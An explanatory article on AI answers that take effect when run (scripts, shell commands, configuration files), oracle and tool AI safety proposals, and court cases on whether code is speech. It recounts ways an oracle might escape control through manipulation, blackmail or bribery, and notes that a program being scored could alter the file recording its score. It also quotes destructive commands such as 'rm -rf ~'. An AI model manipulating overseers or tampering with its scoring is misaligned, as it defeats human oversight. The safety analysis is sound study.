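# Programs, scripts and configurations as AI answers that take effect when run

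## What kinds of AI answer take effect when they are run?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer in text. Much of that text, such as an explanation or a recipe, is for a person to read, but some of it is for a computer to run. An executable answer is an output that a computer can carry out as it stands. For example, an assistant asked for a way to shrink a folder of photographs may reply with a ten-line program. Once somebody starts the program, it will shrink every picture in the folder, whether or not that person has read the code, while written advice would leave the pictures unchanged until somebody acted on it.

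Programming tools began to suggest whole functions around 2018, and from late 2022 ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*). Later systems install software and run commands themselves. People with little or no programming experience now build and publish whole applications by conversation. An experienced developer may be able to inspect the result, but someone who has never programmed mostly can't and has to judge it by whether it seems to work.

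Human mediation is the reading, judging and deciding that a person does between an AI's output and its effect. The amount an executable answer needs depends partly on the person and partly on long-established facts about computers.

### What happens when a program runs

A program is a list of instructions. To run it, the operating system (such as Windows, macOS or Linux) loads the instructions into memory, and the processor carries them out very fast, stopping to ask the user something only where a programmer wrote in a stop. Many instructions only calculate. A program changes things outside itself through other instructions, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, delete one or send data over the network.

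The operating system checks the requests against the program's privileges, which determine what it may read, change or delete. On Linux, each running program has ID numbers for a user and one or more groups, and a new program inherits these from the program that started it, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. So a program that someone starts from a terminal (a window that takes typed commands) ordinarily runs as that person and can delete any file that person could delete, regardless of who wrote the program.

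In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants permissions a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. An AI system that supplies a script is normally not a principal on the user's machine. The user is, so if the script deletes files, the machine's records will show that the user's account deleted them. The paper also sets out the rule of least privilege, by which each program and user gets only the permissions its task needs. Ordinary desktop computers follow this rule loosely at best, so a script for renaming photographs can often read the tax returns in the next folder. Typing `sudo` before a command on Linux or macOS gives the command even more permissions, normally those of an administrator.

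A sandbox is the usual way to limit what a program can access. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a restricted environment that keeps software from using any system resource it isn't authorized to use. Web browsers work this way, which is why a web page normally can't read the visitor's documents. MITRE's *MID-014*, an entry in a catalogue of protective measures for devices, describes a sandbox as removing access that the same code would have as an ordinary user's process. Someone therefore has to provide the sandbox, and a command pasted into a normal terminal runs without one.

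Short programs also often run more code than they contain. A single line can bring in a dependency, which is outside code, usually a package, that a program downloads and runs as part of itself. Russ Cox, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2019, described this as trusting code from a stranger on the internet. Packages have their own dependencies too. Many popular projects on NPM, the main collection of JavaScript packages, depended indirectly on left-pad, a package with one eight-line function. NPM users discovered this in March 2016, when its author deleted it and most of their builds broke. In another of Cox's cases, from 2018, someone slipped code into event-stream, a package for handling streams of events, that harvested Bitcoin wallets from users of a mobile app. The code had far more access than the package's job required.

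A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. NIST's *vulnerability* entry collects more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. A typical example is a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database. It works for every honest visitor, and the person who built it may see nothing wrong for years. A command that deletes the wrong folder is not a vulnerability in this sense, because it does damage without anyone exploiting it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, includes configuration and design decisions among the causes, so software can be vulnerable without faulty code.

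### From shell commands to settings files

This section covers the kinds of executable answer an ordinary user is most likely to meet, plus smart contracts, which are rarer but unusually hard to undo.

- A shell command is a line for the terminal. `mv *.jpg Pictures/` moves the JPEG images in the current folder into a folder called Pictures.
- A script is a short program in a file, for instance one that goes through a folder of scanned invoices and renames each by its date.
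- A database query reads or changes stored records. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2020;` removes old orders. Leave out the part from `WHERE` to the last digit and it removes all of them.
- A spreadsheet macro is a program inside a workbook. One might send a reminder email for every row marked unpaid.
- A small web app can appear inside the chat itself. A request for a mortgage calculator brings up a working calculator, which the browser runs beside the conversation.
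- A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. An escrow contract, for example, holds a buyer's cryptocurrency and pays the seller once the buyer confirms delivery.
- A configuration file holds settings that some other program reads. `PasswordAuthentication no`, in the settings of a server that accepts remote logins, turns off that way of logging in with a password.

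The move command and the query each act once, though their consequences may last (deleted orders stay deleted). The login setting governs every login attempt after the server loads it. An administrator who has no other means of access ready will be locked out, and may not discover this until the next login attempt, perhaps weeks later. A smart contract likewise keeps applying its rules to whoever deals with it.

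The form of the text doesn't determine whether it acts once or has a continuing effect. A script acts once if the user runs it once, but every night if a scheduler runs it nightly. A database query can delete a row, or it can give every account permission to read a table until someone revokes it. With infrastructure as code, a tool creates servers and permissions from files that describe them, so the continuing effects extend to whole computer systems.

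A standing setting is harder to assess than a one-off command because it requires guessing how the setting will affect everyone who ever encounters it, not just what it will do now. Testing it on the day of installation reveals little about those later effects.

### Freeing some disk space

Suppose someone who maintains a small website runs out of disk space and asks an assistant what to do. The website is in a folder called `site`, which contains a folder called `build`, full of files that the computer can regenerate at any time. Deleting `build` is a sensible answer, but the assistant slightly misstates it.

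In the prose version the assistant writes that the `site` folder contains only generated files and is safe to delete. That is wrong. Before the user loses anything, the user must:

1. read the advice and work out which folder it refers to;
2. find that folder in the file manager;
3. decide to delete it, probably with its contents in view;
4. move it to the trash;
5. empty the trash, because the space usually doesn't come back until then.

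A folder full of the user's own pages and pictures is fairly easy to tell from a folder of generated files, and the user has several chances to notice the difference. The user may still miss every chance, and people do delete things they shouldn't.

In the executable version the assistant supplies one line. The right line would be `rm -rf ~/work/site/build`, where `~` stands for the user's home folder. The assistant writes `rm -rf ~/work/site /build`, with a stray space. Before the user loses anything, the user must:

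1. copy the line;
2. paste it into the terminal and press Enter.

The space turns one path into two. The command deletes the whole of `site` and then looks for a folder called `/build` at the top level of the disk, where there probably isn't one. On Linux, `rm` is normally the GNU version, whose manual documents the following behavior. The `r` makes the deletion recursive, so it includes everything inside the folder. The `f`, for "force", makes the program ignore files that don't exist and never prompt the user. So the missing `/build`, the only sign of the mistake, produces no error message. Even if the user has set `rm` to ask before each deletion, a later `f` overrides that setting. By default, the program refuses to delete the root directory, the folder that contains everything else, but `site` is an ordinary folder that the user has permission to delete.

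Four properties of the command account for the difference. It is fast and can delete in seconds a folder that took years to fill. It runs with the user's privileges, which are enough to do this damage. It is hard to undo, since `rm` bypasses the trash. And the user may not be able to read it well enough to catch the error, a single space that hardly anyone would notice without knowing that the shell splits a line at spaces.

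The documentation differs on whether a deleted file can be recovered. GNU's manual says that recovering the contents is usually possible, while the Linux manual page, written by the program's developers, Rubin, MacKenzie and colleagues, says only that some of the contents might be recoverable, given enough expertise or time. Someone who had to ask how to free disk space, and who has no backup, is safer believing the manual page.

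Even people who know the syntax also can't always tell whether a command is safe by reading it. The GNU manual gives the example of developers who sometimes keep a throwaway copy of a system in a folder for building software. Some attach their real `/home` directory inside it for convenience. Months later, having forgotten the attachment, they delete the copy with `rm -rf`, which also deletes everything under `/home`. The command is written correctly and the path is right, but running it is dangerous because of the state of the machine, which the AI system that wrote the command may never have seen.

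The other kinds of executable answer differ from the delete command mainly in whose privileges apply and in what the user can take back.

| Kind of answer | Privileges that apply | Ways to undo the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command or script | The user's, or an administrator's with `sudo` | Depends on the action; for deletions, usually a backup |
| Database query | Those of the database account | Cancelling before the change becomes final, or a backup |
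| Spreadsheet macro | Usually the user's, through the spreadsheet program | An earlier copy of the workbook; nothing recalls a sent email |
| Web app in a chat | Those the browser's sandbox allows | Usually closing it |
| Smart contract | Control over the funds people place in it | Often none, unless the author built one in |
| Configuration file | Those of the program that reads it | Restoring the old file, though not whatever happened meanwhile |

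### Vibe coding, agents and oracles

Vibe coding is making software by describing it in words and accepting the generated code with little or no inspection. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025.

Karpathy described vibe coding half-jokingly but precisely. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote, referring to the displays of which lines a change adds or removes. He pasted error messages back in without comment, and thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The phrase then spread to nearly any programming by conversation, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. Jha and colleagues adopt the broad meaning, under which the amount of human review varies from tool to tool. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues,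 2025) stays closer to Karpathy's meaning, in which the developer watches what the program does and doesn't go through the code line by line. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, argues for keeping the narrow meaning and uses "agentic programming" for the work of people who let an AI write all their code but still review it. His distinction is useful because the broad meaning covers both people who read the code and people who don't.

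An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, for example by running commands, rather than only proposing them. If a user asks it to free some disk space, it could run the delete command itself, with or without first asking the user to approve it. The user then doesn't have to copy and paste the command.

An oracle AI is a proposed AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and thought it might be safer than unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. Much of the hope for such a system depended on a person weighing each answer before it had any effect. A shell command such as `rm -rf ~/work/site /build` is formally an answer to a question, but it deletes both of the directories it names when run.

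## Why did oracle safety rely on a person between the answer and the world?

Oracle proposals began with the worry that an AI system far more capable than people might have aims that conflict with human interests. If it could act freely, people might be unable to stop it. An oracle would run on an isolated computer, so its answers would affect the world only through the people who acted on them.

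Even a perfectly isolated oracle would still affect the world through its answers, as people who favoured oracles acknowledged. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) note that it might get its controllers to give it more control. Citing the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, they list social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery and answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to the system's release. Most of these methods work by influencing a person. Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, with surprising success. The person was therefore both the safeguard and the part most likely to fail, and people mostly pictured the danger as a persuasive text.

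### A tool that only shows its plan

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that writers on oracles assumed an agent trapped in a box. He proposed "tool AI" instead and gave Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow, change or ignore it.

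Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. A tool calculates which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given a fixed set of data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its probable intermediate effects and other actions that score well. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers can normally separate the calculating from the acting, so they can leave the acting out.

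But suppose the best action is to run a certain program. The program is itself a complete description of that action, so the display contains everything a computer needs to carry it out. The programmers have built a system that doesn't act on its answers, as Karnofsky wanted, but the user can still carry out the action by pasting the program and running it.

Jaan Tallinn had raised something close to this a year earlier, in an exchange published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn was a programmer and a donor to the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation that Karnofsky was assessing. He pointed out that someone could connect a trivial "master" program to an oracle. The program might request improvements to the oracle's source code and install them, or repeatedly query the oracle about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen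 in the atmosphere. Tallinn borrowed a classification from a book Nick Bostrom was then writing, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*: oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. He asked whether it wasn't rather trivial to turn Karnofsky's tool into a genie or a sovereign by adding a loop.

Karnofsky said probably, though not definitely. He had already replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anybody's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". That was fair in 2011, when he was talking about cars, but it did not predict how people would use code. Today's coding agents are language models with a master program attached. The simplest version is a short loop that sends the model's command to a terminal, sends the result back to the model and repeats. Many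 reasonable people find this tempting because it saves them copying and pasting. Karnofsky, however, was imagining someone who had just switched on a machine able to design superweapons, and he expected that person to be afraid to let it act on its own.

Both men therefore took designs and source code seriously as answers. Karnofsky called his hypothetical tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried mainly about greedy or malicious users. He thought it would be safe with a well-intentioned user who was willing to let other people impose checks. Tallinn was less sure, since a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question could cause a disaster that nobody intended. Ordinary experience with scripts supports Tallinn's view, since people who paste a bad delete command usually mean well.

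Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had asked about code even earlier. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines asking an oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. He argues that an oracle that could answer correctly would already have to contain a solution to the whole problem of making AI safe, so asking it doesn't avoid that problem. He also worried about people "casting spells that they couldn't have written themselves". His example was politicians with nuclear weapons, but the phrase also fits non-programmers running code they couldn't have written.

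Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss programs as answers. Their sample questions concern company profits, share prices, research projects and a medical treatment.

### What the reader contributes

Karnofsky's driver has to understand the route well enough to follow it, and she can refuse it. During the hour-long drive, she may see a sign for a closed bridge. She can also use the route for something else, such as estimating the cost of petrol.

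A bookkeeper with 4,000 scanned invoices might ask an assistant for a script that renames each one by its date. Some of her suppliers write 3 April as 03/04 and others as 04/03, but the script reads every date the same way.

If she renamed the invoices by hand, she would have to look at each date and decide what it meant, but she can run the script without understanding the dates.

She can wait as long as she likes before starting the script, but once started it takes effect almost immediately. If she were renaming the files by hand, she would probably notice within the first few dozen invoices that one supplier's seemed to be dated in the future. The script will have renamed all 4,000 before she has read the first few names.

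She can still refuse, since nothing happens unless she runs the script. But refusal is cruder now, because she has to accept or refuse 4,000 decisions at once, and if she can't read the code she has little to base a refusal on. She can also still choose how to use the answer, and this may matter most. She could copy ten invoices into another folder and try the script there, or ask a colleague to look at it, though she would first have to suspect that a script might go wrong in some such way.

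### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted designs that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent. Their deliberately pessimistic model assumes that the oracle picks whichever output brings it the highest reward, a score it tries to maximise. It also assumes that escaping from its computer brings the highest reward of all, and that at least one possible output leads to escape. Without further restrictions, the oracle picks such an output.

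Their low-bandwidth oracle can't pick it, because people have restricted the choice:

1. People estimate the length of the shortest message that could lead to an escape.
2. They draw up a list of permitted answers, all of them shorter than that. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".
3. The oracle picks one answer from the list.
4. People act on the answer and watch what happens.
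5. The oracle gets a reward that depends on how well the answer turned out, and the episode ends.

In one example, the oracle is given a list of companies and picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the best performer, 0 for the worst, and a value in between for the others, according to rank. The reward must depend on that one answer alone, because otherwise the oracle could gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

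The restriction is severe. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Ten such choices can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, so an answer from a list of 1,000 carries just under 10 bits. A script of 2,000 bytes, or perhaps 50 lines, can carry up to 16,000 bits, at 8 bits per byte. A working script carries much less than that, because most files of that length are gibberish and real code is repetitive. Even at a twentieth of the maximum, it would carry about 80 times as much information as the answer from the list.

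But length is a poor guide to danger when a machine will run the answer. The command `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the contents of the user's home folder, is eight characters long, or 64 bits. The faulty command in the disk-space example is 25 characters long. Armstrong and O'Rourke's shortest dangerous message is one that gets the oracle released. If it does so by persuading somebody, it probably needs at least a few sentences. A command can be shorter because a terminal runs it without anyone having to be persuaded.

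The protection comes from restricting the system to a fixed list of answers. Engineers at a web hosting company could write and test 1,000 maintenance commands and let an AI system choose among them. Each choice would carry under 10 bits of information but would run an entire program. The answer would be executable and still fairly safe because people had checked every command in advance, though the system could choose the wrong one for the situation.

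Someone could also get a whole script from an oracle that only answers yes or no, by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on. A 2,000-byte script would take 16,000 questions, or about four and a half hours at one question a second.

Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw a version of this. They imagine people who trust no message longer than 5 bits but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. These people might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This causes no problem if they can check the first half of the answer and reward the first oracle before running the second. But if they can't judge the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break down into parts that people can verify one at a time.

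The bits of a script fail that test, since bit number 7,301 is neither right nor wrong by itself. The objection therefore shows that yes-or-no answers are not safe in themselves, and the design withstands it only by ruling out this use. Bigger pieces are easier to verify, because a programmer could ask for one function, test it, and then ask for the next. But a ten-line function may take up 400 bytes, or 3,200 bits, which is easily enough to contain something harmful that the tests miss.

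Language models write in something like the forbidden way. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, typically from a list of around 100,000, so each choice carries at most about 17 bits, and nobody verifies one token before the model produces the next.

### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It removes the reward for influencing a reader:

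1. People ask about something measurable, for instance a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers with a number.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated scorer waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for how close it came.
4. The rest of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

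Manipulating a reader earns the oracle nothing, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the true price, o is the oracle's answer, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The score has to favour honest forecasts, as −(F − o)² does. Suppose the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An answer of 15 will be off by 5 either way and score −25. An answer of 20 will score either 0 or −100, for an average of −50. The oracle therefore does best by giving the average price it expects if nobody reads the forecast.

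That last condition has a drawback, which Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no prediction were published.

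Armstrong and O'Rourke don't claim that their design works for programs, so the reasoning from here on goes beyond their paper. A share price becomes known in time whether or not anybody read the forecast, but nothing similar shows whether a program was any good unless something runs it. The closest case they consider is the medical treatment. They write that people must actually test the treatment when an erasure occurs to get useful information about whether it works. By the same logic, the scorer would have to run the program.

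Running an answer to score it undermines the design, which works only as long as the scorer is safe from manipulation. A forecast of 15 can't affect the scorer, which just subtracts it from another number. But a program under test takes effect on the scorer's machine before anyone has read it, and it might be able to change the file that records the score. The scorer could run the program in a sandbox, but then the scheme is only as safe as the sandbox.

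A program can sometimes be scored without being run, but each method has drawbacks. The scorer could compare it with a program already known to be correct, but anyone who has that program hardly needs the oracle. The scorer could search for forbidden commands, but that reveals little about whether the program does its job. It could check a mathematical proof supplied with the program, but only if someone had stated exactly what the program should do. Or people could write the program themselves and ask the oracle how many of 500 test files the program will handle correctly. The answer is a number, which suits the design well, but the oracle would no longer be supplying programs.

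Even a scorer that no program could corrupt would reward only what it tested. As Armstrong and O'Rourke stress, the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the scoring works for answers they never see. A clean-up script could get a perfect score on a test machine and still wipe out `/home` on a computer where somebody had attached that folder in the wrong place. The owner would lose the files even though the oracle had no incentive to delete them.

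### Is an oracle still safer?

Yudkowsky's main complaint in *Dreams of Friendliness* was that answering questions is an active process. To find a good answer among all possible ones, a system must choose what to learn and how to think, and he considered any search that powerful to be dangerous in itself. He didn't rule out an oracle, but he said that getting a machine to only answer questions, in the way its programmers meant, was a large unsolved problem. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that modern software already does a lot of searching and then only displays the result.

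This dispute matters less for executable answers than one might expect. Karnofsky conceded that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. A driver who follows the wrong route may end up in the wrong town. If the answer is a script, the misinterpretation takes effect when the user runs it, and the damage is the same whether or not the system had any goals.

In 2022 Yudkowsky went further, arguing that no output of a very capable AI could be both decisive, meaning powerful enough to secure the world against other dangerous AI systems, and possible for people to check before using it. If he is right, human review adds nothing in the cases that matter most. The claim is sweeping and hard to test. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone with a calculator can multiply together. His claim depends on whether any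 decisive answer is like that. A large program seems unlikely to be, because even careful readers miss a lot in code. The claim doesn't extend to the bookkeeper's script, which she can check well enough on ten copied invoices.

Other sceptics doubted that people would keep acting on an oracle's answers themselves, even if oracles were safe. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that there would still be an economic incentive to build agents, because an AI that can act gets more done, better and faster. Steven Byrnes called this argument backwards in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He reasoned that society will eventually have to agree to forbid some kinds of AI, and that a ban is easier to enforce if the rule is simple. He proposed that highly general AI systems be allowed to do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen", a rule that outside auditors might be able to verify.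 He assumed that researchers had already found a way to make the answers honest. In 2022 he added a note that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

A script on a screen is also pixels, so an auditor could find that an office complied with Byrnes's rule even if everyone there ran whatever appeared. One commenter on his post made the related point that people who are technically still in the loop may make little difference in practice. Leaving them out can even allow faster reactions, as in high-frequency trading.

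Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI still seems right for code, though the safety advantage is smaller than for advice. An agent that gets an error message can keep trying other commands with nobody watching. A script from a chatbot does nothing until somebody runs it, so the user can leave it overnight, test it on copies of the files or show it to a friend who programs. But the people who imagined oracles assumed a supervisor who knew that the machine might be trying to trick them, and someone in a hurry to rename 4,000 invoices is unlikely to be that suspicious.

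## Is handing over a program saying something or doing something?

Suppose the bookkeeper runs her script and it misdates several hundred of the 4,000 invoices. One could say that the assistant gave her a wrong answer and she renamed the files, or that the assistant renamed them with her help. Which description we choose affects who should have prevented the mistake and who should pay for it. American courts faced a similar question around 2000, when they had to decide whether software counts as speech.

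### Three views of one script

On one view, every output of an AI system is an action, because the system selects it for its effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward-seeking oracle selects its outputs in roughly this way. A narrower formal definition from 2026 counts a system as an agent if its output is code to be executed.

The action view implies that the assistant acted as soon as the script appeared on the screen, before any file had changed. This view has some support, because developers train coding models partly by running the code they produce and rewarding code that passes tests, so training favours scripts for what they do. But under this view, a script the bookkeeper deletes unread would also be an action, and so would a paragraph explaining how to rename files by hand. The view is a useful reminder to developers that all outputs have effects, but it gives no reason to treat the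 script differently from the paragraph.

On the answer view, code is an answer until somebody runs it, so the act is the user's. The bookkeeper chose to press Enter, but she did so to rename her invoices by date. She didn't decide that the script should always read 03/04 as 3 April, and she may not have known there was a decision to make. The answer view also attributes the act solely to whoever runs the script. If an agent had run the same script for her, the act would have been the agent's, even though her understanding of the script would have been the same.

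On the degree view, handing over a program is partly saying and partly doing, and the balance depends on how much the user applies her own judgement before the program takes effect. If the bookkeeper tries the script on ten copies, notices the odd dates and asks for a correction, the script has served mostly as advice. If she pastes it in without checking, she has only said what she wants and run the script, and everything else depends on what the script contains.

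The degree view fits the example best, but it has two awkward consequences. Nobody can tell from the script alone to what degree it is an answer, because the assistant might give the same script to a programmer and to the bookkeeper. And if users who exercised less judgement were less responsible, they could avoid blame by not reading the script. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to distinguish how much a user decided from how much the user should have decided. A programmer who ran the script unread would have decided as little as the bookkeeper but would be more to blame.

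### Code written for other people to read

The court cases concern the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. They don't settle who is to blame when a program does damage, and people, not AIs, wrote all the programs involved. But the judges had to say what a program is, and their disagreements match the three views fairly well.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two programs written in C, and later in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him that he needed a licence to export any of these versions, though it later stopped claiming that the paper needed one. By the time of the appeal in his case, putting encryption code on the internet could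 count as exporting it under the export rules.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down the licensing rules by two votes to one. The majority held that source code, the text that programmers write, is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, had given the court a method for finding a square root, written in both English and Lisp, a programming language. For the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess of 1 and averages the guess with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 1.5. Repeating the step gives about 1.417, close to the true value of 1.414. A trained reader can learn the method from either version.

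The government replied that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. The majority answered that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it, meaning translates it into the low-level instructions called object code. It added that a small amount of "direct functionality" can't remove the protection that expression otherwise has. The judges noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said that this shouldn't let the government license speech.

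This reasoning supports the answer view, but for code quite unlike the bookkeeper's script. Snuffle couldn't encrypt anything as published, because Bernstein had left out a mathematical function at its core, and its readers were cryptographers. A script in a language such as Python runs straight from its source text, so the user doesn't have to compile it first. Judge Nelson's dissent fits the bookkeeper's case better. He wrote that most people want only to use encryption code, not discuss it, and that few can understand what a line of it does. He concluded that such code is "more like conduct than speech".

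Even the majority said that much software surely isn't expressive, and it took no position on object code. The opinion lost its legal force within five months, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it by an order in the same case, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), so that a larger group of judges could rehear the appeal.

### Customers who follow signals

The company AVCO sold trading software called Recurrence. The program tracked the prices of currency futures (contracts to exchange a currency at a later date) and displayed signals to buy or sell. The customer then phoned a broker to place the order. In its advertisements, AVCO told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and promised that there was nothing to interpret. It also claimed spectacular profits without disclosing that the figures came from simulated trades. Actual trading with the system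 led to substantial losses.

The government's futures regulator sued, charging among other things that AVCO had failed to register as a trading adviser. Anthony Vartuli, the company's owner, argued that the signals were speech and that the government couldn't require registration before he spoke.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this argument for Recurrence as AVCO had sold it. The signals were meant to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". For First Amendment purposes, the court saw no material difference between a customer who phoned in each signal and an electronic link that placed the trade automatically.

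Vartuli should have won on the answer view, because the signals were words on a screen and each customer was free not to call the broker. The court instead asked how much the customer was supposed to think, which is the degree view's test. It accepted that some buyers had doubtless used Recurrence only for advice, and said that the same signals may well have been protected speech for them. It therefore ordered the trial court to narrow its injunction to systems for automatic trading.

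The decision also suggests a way to apply the degree view without knowing what every user thought. The Second Circuit looked at how AVCO had marketed the program and meant people to use it. By that test, a company that advertises apps for people who never want to see code is closer to AVCO than one whose tool explains each change and encourages the user to check it. AVCO itself took inconsistent positions, telling the trial court that the evidence of losses was flawed because those customers hadn't followed the system.

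The judges were wary of extending their ruling to other kinds of instructions, such as those given by doctors, military officers and restaurant customers. They said each kind needs careful analysis before anyone concludes that it isn't protected speech.

### Code that works at a click

A year later the same court decided *Universal v Corley* (2001). Corley ran a magazine for hackers whose website had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. Film studios sued under a law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. Abelson and other computer scientists filed a brief supporting Corley's side, which took the answer view, arguing that without human intervention code does nothing and "is as passive as a cake recipe".

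The court agreed with part of it. A recipe is speech even though following it requires an oven, and a program is speech if a programmer can learn something by reading it. But a recipe produces nothing until someone understands it, decides to use it and cooks, while code may need only "a single click of a mouse". The judges concluded that a program has a speech component and a functional component, and that the government may regulate the functional one. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key engraved with a slogan, which a law could ban because it opens jail cells, without targeting the slogan. They therefore upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it.

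One objection is that a program has no effect until someone runs it. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, conceded this, and the appeals court quoted his response at length. He reasoned that many people will bypass a security measure if they can, so once a program for doing so is available, the only rational assumption is that someone will use it. He concluded that publishing the program is closely enough connected to the harm to justify regulating the program for what it does. His argument concerned a tool for bypassing security that could spread worldwide in perfect copies, which the bookkeeper's script is not. Still, part of his reasoning applies here. The more predictable it is that people will run whatever they receive, the less their decision to run it separates the supplier from the result.

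This puts *Universal v Corley* somewhere between the action view and the degree view. The court said that the "momentary intercession of human action" doesn't diminish a program's functional component. The bookkeeper's script would therefore have the same functional component if a programmer used it and read every line, whereas on the degree view his reading would make it more of an answer. The two decisions are compatible because the judges in Corley's case were classifying a program, while those in Vartuli's were classifying a way of using one.

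The court also distinguished three audiences a programmer might address through code. Communication with the computer is never protected speech, communication with the program's user may or may not be, and communication with another programmer can be. Bernstein and Corley both relied on the last of these. The bookkeeper's script has no programmer as its audience, because it goes to a computer and to someone who can't read it.

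In a footnote to the opinion, the judges came close to describing AI assistants. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist, had testified that programs could already translate English descriptions into source code. The judges called these programs rudimentary but expected computers to become increasingly able to carry out instructions written for people. A user can now paste written advice into an agent that carries it out, so even the prose paragraph about renaming files may take little more than a click to put into effect.

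### Who pays when generated code does damage?

Companies that offer AI assistants generally take the answer view in their terms of use. They ask users to check outputs before relying on them and don't guarantee that the outputs are correct. A programmer can reasonably be expected to check a short script, but the bookkeeper can't review the code, even if she agreed to the terms.

In the European Union, such warnings will soon protect companies less. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put it into effect, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. As of early October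 2026, they therefore don't apply to any product.

The directive's recitals, numbered explanations at the start that guide courts in interpreting the rules, treat software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Software here includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The rules also cover products that a business supplies free of charge, so a commercial AI assistant is a product even in a free version.

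It is much less clear whether a script written by the assistant is also a product. The recitals exclude information, such as "the mere source code of software". The 2022 proposal, whose text appears in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, called source code "pure information". Yet the recitals also state that software can cause damage "through its execution", and the bookkeeper's script is source code that a computer can execute as it stands. A script is both a text and a working program, but the drafters seem to have thought of the two as separate, much as the Ninth Circuit did.

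There is an exception for some files that control machines. A design file for a 3D printer is a product if a business supplies it, because the printer automatically turns it into an object. The same reasoning would also apply to scripts, but the exception covers only files for making physical things.

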